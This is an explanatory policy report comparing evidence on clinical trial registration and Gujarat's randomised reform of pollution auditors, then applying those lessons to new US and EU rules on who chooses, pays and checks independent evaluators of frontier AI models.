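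A trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe a trial in advance, including the main result they plan to measure. In 2005 the medical editors' committee began requiring registration before the first patient enrolled, as a condition of publication in its members' journals. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs and medical devices. Researchers must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within 12 months of the trial's main completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

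Registration makes it harder to hide a trial that went badly, because anyone can see that it took place. It also makes it harder to change a trial's main outcome after seeing the results. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who can pick their main outcome afterwards therefore have a 40% chance of being able to report a false success, compared with 2.5% if they have to name it beforehand. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which makes the difference smaller, but it can still be large.

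#### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin reviewed 55 heart trials. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had appeared in the US registry before publication, but none of the earlier ones had.

The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the study rules out some other explanations. The later trials didn't use tougher comparisons, since 64% tested the treatment against a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Industry influence hadn't disappeared either, because 23 of the 25 later trials had received some industry money or free drugs.

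The best evidence that registration mattered comes from outcomes that the researchers had not named as the main one. In 12 of the 25 later trials, at least one other heart-related measure showed a significant benefit. If the researchers could have made one of those measures the main outcome, 48% to 56% of the later trials might have counted as successes, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their original main outcome. That is close to the 57% success rate from before 2000.

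Still, this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at about the same time. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, so a new treatment had less room to improve outcomes. The NHLBI became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas individual researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effect of the date. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the change.

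The US registry opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Researchers must have registered those 18 after designing them, and in many cases probably after enrolling patients. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes once they saw the results, but for most of these trials it wasn't the advance commitment that the editors later required.

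These were also publicly funded trials, run by an agency that was unusually keen on transparency. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, which examined research dominated by companies, found no such effect. Registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug about as often as unregistered trials, even after allowing for size, blinding and industry sponsorship. One possible reason is that companies registered the trials they expected to go well. Together the two studies suggest that registration can help prevent selective reporting, but they don't show that it reduces bias in company trials.

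#### Missing results and unpaid fines

Many researchers have not followed the rules. *Registration of published randomized trials* pools 19 earlier studies covering 5,144 trials and estimates that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Journals were still publishing many unregistered trials ten years after the editors' announcement.

Reporting the results has been a problem too. The US law took full effect only in January 2018, according to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that the registry had no results for 29.6% of the trials that were past their deadline and very likely subject to the law. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Some of the overdue trials had public funding, so missing results aren't always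 a company's attempt to hide unfavourable findings.

The agency can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, which would come to more than $3.6 million over a year. However, McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, only eight formal notices of noncompliance and no fines. There may be few formal notices partly because most companies complied after the first warning. The agency later sent noncompliance letters to two drug companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October, as Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

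*Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work in which some researchers had deliberately left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid the deadline for disclosing results.

The law also does not cover most of the more than 500,000 entries on ClinicalTrials.gov, including observational studies and the earliest drug trials, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. A company that wants to familiarise doctors with its drug can therefore run an observational study without having to register it or report the results under this law. Review articles like the one on glyphosate are not covered either.

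Registration would have done little to stop Merck's ADVANTAGE trial. The company had a clear main outcome and reported it, and it would not have had to tell the registry who chose the doctors or whether anyone was tracking their prescriptions.

### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different approach on factories in Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an auditor they chose and paid. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reported to the state regulator.

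The old system had safeguards. An audit team needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

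The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years.

| | Old system | New system | What the change prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice of auditor** | The plant hired one | Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor |
| **Payment** | The plant paid, at a price it negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees | Paying for a good result, or for an audit too cheap to be real |
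| **Checking** | Very little | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced | Inventing readings |
| **Reward for accuracy** | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy | Taking the higher fee and still measuring carelessly |

#### More honest reports

To check how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers had the same colleges also make surprise visits to some of those plants. Auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for smoke particles, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false reading would look plausible.

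Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the repeat checks. Under the new system, the gap was about 5 points. Auditors still reported some false readings, particularly just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. This is perhaps the study's most useful finding, because it means the improvement came from the same auditors behaving differently, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Under the new rules, the plant could no longer choose or pay its auditor, and somebody might check the auditor's work.

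#### Less pollution from the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The regulator's habits explain this pattern. It rarely imposed its harshest penalties on plants slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of severe penalties. If the regulator had never punished anyone, honest audits would probably have changed little.

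*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, says plants cut their emissions of air and water pollutants by 28%. But the paper found no clear change in air pollution.

#### Which part worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported did jump at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors at plants under the old system became more accurate shortly after a surprise check there. These comparisons hint at separate effects, but they weren't randomised, so they are weaker evidence than the main result.

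There are good reasons to think that the parts depend on each other, so a government that copied only the cheapest one couldn't expect the same results. If auditors get higher fees but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money without doing better audits. If the plant still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor get hired, despite occasional checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements.

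The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the checks might start to collude with the auditors. Pollution is unusually easy to check, because a second person can measure the same chimney ten days later. Two careful experts may disagree about whether a drug's side effects are acceptable, which makes it harder to reward the more accurate one.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. In every other audit market they knew of, companies hired their own auditors. Even after the accounting scandals that led to a US reform in 2002, Congress declined to make companies change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US financial regulator had supported the idea.

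#### What happened next

Gujarat adopted part of the package in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. The state's guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State*.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also call for random assignment. The rules bar auditors from having financial or family ties to the project they examine. They leave the size and payment of fees to later guidelines, although payment was a central part of the experiment. They also include audits assigned by the company itself among an auditor's tasks. Unless the guidelines settle how this fits with random assignment, companies may still be able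 to choose their auditors for some purposes.

If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. This guards against a captive auditor, but it would also let a captive official overrule an honest auditor. The public might never find out, because the rules don't require anyone to publish the audit reports, as two law students point out in Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. An auditor who released a report without permission would be guilty of professional misconduct.

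### Ranking the rules by strength of evidence

The Gujarat reform ranks first because it is the only one of these rules tested in a randomised experiment, and the experiment measured pollution as well as auditors' reports. Registration ranks second, with suggestive but conflicting evidence. Lawsuits are harder to rank. They provide excellent proof of what companies did in the past, but the ranking is about preventing new promotional studies, and there is almost no evidence on whether lawsuits do that.

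| Rank | Rule | Evidence that it works | How companies can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent assignment, payment and checking of auditors | Randomised experiment: far fewer false reports and less pollution | Collusion with the checkers, or audits that the company still commissions |
| 2 | Registration and reporting of trials | Far fewer positive heart trials after registration, but no difference among cancer trials | Late or missing results, and exempt types of study |
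| 3 | Lawsuits | Proof of past cases; effect on later behaviour unknown | Settlements, sealed files and careful wording |
| 4 | Disclosure of authors, payments and data | Reveals ties, but little sign that studies improve | Acknowledgements in place of authorship, and incomplete disclosures |
| 5 | Bans on promotional studies | Almost none | A stated scientific purpose, or a design that the ban doesn't cover |

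A rule may rank low only because nobody has tested it properly. European regulators could improve the evidence on their ban by publishing every study plan they reject as promotional, along with the company's reply. Researchers could then check whether companies dropped those studies or ran them under a different design.

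## Rules now being written for AI evaluators

The main US and EU rules for AI evaluators normally leave it to the developer to choose and pay the evaluator. The factories in Gujarat polluted less once they no longer had that control over their auditors.

Many of these rules haven't taken effect. As of December 2026, no US law in force requires the developers of the most capable models to undergo an outside audit. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish their safety policies since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January 2027. Neither law requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley.

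| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses and pays | What the public sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Developer | Summary and redacted report | Recommendations, possible penalties |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | No required findings | No required response |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration from 2029 | Developer | Details of the auditor, not the audit | Suggested remedies, sent to the developer |
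| EU Code of Practice | In effect for companies that sign | Developer | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | Possible action under the EU's AI Act |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Developer | Depends on the contract | No legal penalty |

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits will apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million.

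The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer hire and pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. That clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, could audit Anthropic.

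The auditor must be given all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls.

Much of the audit concerns a safety framework that the developer writes itself. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that scores above 40% on a set of virology questions, while another sets its limit at 90%. Both then release models that score 70%. An honest auditor would report a violation at the first company and none at the second, although the models are equally dangerous by this measure. The audit therefore gives developers some reason to promise less, though a very weak framework might attract criticism.

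Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. This rule is stricter than the practice in METR's four-company pilot, where many redactions were not marked.

The state also gets the redacted copy, so officials deciding whether to act on a bad finding may lack some of the evidence for it unless they obtain the full report through an investigation. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a model and for five years afterward. This requirement is valuable in light of the Merck and Monsanto cases, because a court could still order the copy's release.

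A bad audit doesn't stop a release. The state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. That is 0.6% of the minimum revenue at which the audit rule applies to a developer. Lawsuits may worry developers more. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court. This risk gives developers a reason to fix problems before the audit, but also to hire an auditor who words findings gently.

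The act also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The yearly audit covers this rule, so auditors should be comparing the company's announcements with its evidence. The rule could apply to a developer that misquoted its own auditor, as HireVue did. But the act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so the rule would not cover HireVue's claims about fairness.

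### California: vetting evaluators that nobody has to hire

California passed two laws on evaluators in September 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates an official status called "independent verification organisation". A state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria, and can withdraw the status from evaluators for conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports. Under the law, no developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the senator who wrote it calls it a voluntary framework in a California Senate press release.

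Evaluators may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. They must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but nobody has to publish the evaluation results.

A developer might still want such an audit for use in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Connecticut's pilot scheme offers companies something similar, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This may persuade companies to accept scrutiny they would otherwise avoid, but it also means that some will commission audits mainly for their legal defence, where an unfavourable audit would be of little use.

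AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with California law must first register with the state. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must avoid any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" likely to impair their independence. That wording covers business partnerships more clearly than the Illinois act does. Auditors also can't assess their own work, and anyone who worked for the developer on the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it.

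The rule is weaker for people moving the other way, from auditor to client. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking one during the audit. An auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company a few days later. Licensed accounting firms can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards instead.

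The auditor's report must list its limitations, including anything the auditor couldn't assess, but the report goes to the client. If the client publicised only the good news, readers would have no right to see the rest. Auditors must also print their registration number in their advertisements. The state's website will explain that registration isn't an endorsement, but a reader who sees only the number could easily mistake it for an endorsement.

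### The EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already expects outsiders to test individual models. Signing is voluntary, but companies can follow the code to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

The company appoints the evaluator, and the code lets it skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the first has the same weakness as any safety case that rests on an earlier model. A company could abuse the second by offering so little time or money that few evaluators would be willing to do the work.

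Signatories send full reports on their models to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where these help to assess or reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine developers that break the act. It can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model if it is investigating a serious risk or if the developer's information is inadequate. This is the only power among these rules that lets a government appoint an evaluator the company did not choose.

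### Promises and professional standards

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates put into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*.)

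The companies will therefore choose auditors before they know the standards those auditors may have to apply. This may not matter much if the auditors spend January preparing, but a company could also pick an auditor that suits it and then argue for standards that suit that auditor. The companies have only promised to meet the two dates, so missing one would not break the law.

AI companies made an earlier promise of this kind at the White House in July 2023, when they pledged to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's HAI institute, described implementation as "uneven" more than a year later.

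Evaluators have also written standards for themselves. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators need at least the freedom to ask the model any question, and ideally access to its inner workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and how they present the results. They should be open about their methods. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators should not assess a developer if they or their close family own shares in it.

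Readers can use AEF-1 to describe what went wrong in a particular evaluation. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute ran out of time when testing GPT-6 Astra, so under AEF-1 that evaluation fell short on time, however good the institute's work was. But as Adan and colleagues point out, the standard assumes an evaluator who already has enough access to be judged by it, so it doesn't help one to whom the company never gives access.

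STREAM, a reporting standard researchers proposed in 2025, sets out what developers should report about their chemical and biological tests. A system card that follows it explains why each test is relevant to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, how well people do on the same test, and how the results led to the conclusion. OpenAI's Astra card included much of this, but the 2025 reports that Stein-Perlman criticised often did not. STREAM has the same weakness as CONSORT, the checklist for drug trials, because a developer can complete every item and still have chosen an easy test.

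### Proposals to take the choice away from developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger protections than any of these laws contain. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between developers and auditors in either direction would face a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor.

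They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how far an auditor relied on the company's word. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, though nobody yet knows how to do this. A label like this would have helped readers of ORCAA's audit of HireVue, because the audit relied on HireVue's own calculations.

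Brundage and colleagues want researchers to look urgently for other ways of paying auditors. Kalkar and colleagues offer a detailed plan for one, which would work as follows:

1. The law requires AI companies to pay fees into a common fund, which neither they nor the evaluators control.
2. Qualified evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system and the methods.
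3. An independent committee picks the evaluator. The company can object to a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but can't choose a replacement.
4. The evaluator records the plan before testing begins and explains any later changes. Its report separates the planned tests from anything it tried afterwards.
5. The fund pays the evaluator for completing stages of the work, whatever the result.
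6. A separate reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto.

An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

Companies in other industries already pay for scrutiny without choosing who provides it. US drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that help fund the FDA's reviews of their products, and publicly traded companies fund the body that oversees their auditors. Britain's financial regulator can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. These examples do not show that the scrutiny is always good.

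The plan depends on several bodies that don't exist yet, including the fund and the organisation that would decide who is qualified. The public would receive only a short statement of each evaluation's scope, result and limitations, while the full report would go to the company and the oversight body. Readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, much as they did with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, but they would at least know that the company being evaluated had not picked the evaluator.

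Both groups of researchers also have an interest in the outcome. Several researchers in Kalkar's group work for evaluation organisations, and Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models. More mandatory auditing would bring such organisations more work. This is a reason to check their claims about how much auditing is needed, but it doesn't weaken the argument about who should pay, which rests on experience in other industries.

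The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce. A separate draft bill would protect evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That might encourage cautious firms to enter the field, but it would also remove one of the few ways to punish an evaluator for careless work.

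### Researchers whom nobody invited

The developer neither chooses nor pays outsiders who test a released product without its help. The ACLU tested Amazon's face recognition software this way. But AI developers' terms of use often forbid users from trying to make a model misbehave, which safety researchers may need to do. Stanford HAI reports that none of seven leading developers fully protected such research, and that some researchers had lost their accounts after reporting flaws.

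A *safe harbour* is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates called for one in March 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, also recommended safe harbours, along with outside evaluations and whistleblower protection. SB 813 followed up the recommendation on outside evaluations, but neither it nor AB 1405 includes a safe harbour, so California has so far done more for evaluators hired by developers than for researchers whose testing developers don't want.

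Developers worry, with reason, that someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only people who follow established good practice. A safe harbour wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased models or internal records, so it can supplement audits but not replace them.

### Expertise, security, cost and box-ticking

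In August 2025 the software industry group BSA opposed AB 1405, partly because it considered AI auditing too immature to regulate. BSA represents companies that might have to undergo the audits, but it has a point. Kalkar and colleagues, who favour much more evaluation, agree that qualified evaluators are few and mix socially and professionally with developers' staff. Many questions also lack reliable evaluation methods. California's legislators eventually moved the start of registration from 2027, the date in earlier drafts, to 2029.

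Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand these models best have worked for the companies that make them. AB 1405's 12-month rule reduces this effect by applying only to a person's former employer, so someone who had just left OpenAI's safety team could still audit Google. A ban that also covered the former employer's competitors would exclude far more people.

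Audits also create a security risk, because an auditor who learns how to train a powerful model, or how to get past its safeguards, could leak the information or become a target for spies. Charnock and colleagues suggest background checks, supervised visits and limits on what evaluators can take away. The Illinois act lets developers impose similar restrictions, including on taking notes and copying documents. These precautions are sensible for a file on biological weapons, but if developers applied them to everything, auditors would have to write detailed reports from memory.

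A state agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If the estimate still holds and 50 auditors register, the average fee could be $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could pay that easily, but a small non-profit or university group might not be able to, in which case the state would lose some of the evaluators with the fewest commercial ties.

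Both critics and supporters of audits fear that audits will turn into box-ticking. A yearly audit is especially likely to lag behind the technology. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months. Roughly six could therefore come out between one audit and the next. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change. That would help, though somebody would have to keep checking the conditions.

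### How the AI rules compare with older ones

| What helped elsewhere | Closest AI rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a study in advance | Illinois developers must publish how they set danger thresholds | A public list of planned tests |
| Compulsory reporting of results | Illinois developers must summarise risk assessments and their results when they release a model | Results for models they never release |
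| Assigning evaluators | The European Commission can appoint experts in some cases | Routine assignment |
| Paying evaluators from a common fund | None | A law that sets up the fund |
| Repeating some of the tests | None as a matter of routine | A second evaluator with the same access |

Compulsory reporting has the closest counterpart in AI. An Illinois act will require developers to disclose their evaluation results and how far outside evaluators were involved, much as drug companies must post a summary of a completed trial. This could make it harder for a company to drop an evaluator quietly before a release. But the act doesn't explicitly require developers to list evaluations that ended early, so a company might describe only the ones that finished.

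The AI counterpart to advance trial registration is weaker. If a drug company changes a trial's main outcome, the original stays in the registry, where anyone can compare the two. In Illinois, a developer that makes a major change to its safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could relax a threshold, release a model that would have failed the old one, and explain the change almost a month later. Requiring developers to publish the change before the release would close this gap with almost no added burden.

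The rules now being written include no routine repeat checks, although a state could add them without waiting for a common fund. Suppose an evaluator misreports one in ten of its tests, and a second evaluator repeats 6 of the 30 tests in each yearly audit, the same 20% share as in Gujarat. If a repeat always exposed a false result, the chance of catching at least one would be 47% in the first year (1 − 0.9⁶) and 85% over three years, which would give an evaluator that wanted to stay in business good reason to be careful.

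The second evaluator would need access to the same version of the model. A model's score can also vary from one run to the next, so the checkers would have to decide in advance how large a difference was suspicious. Kalkar and colleagues also reject paying evaluators more for finding more failures, because that would reward exaggeration.

Gujarat's regulator could also shut down a plant if its audit results were bad enough. The audit rules in Illinois and California don't give any official a comparable power to halt a model's release when an auditor finds the model unsafe.
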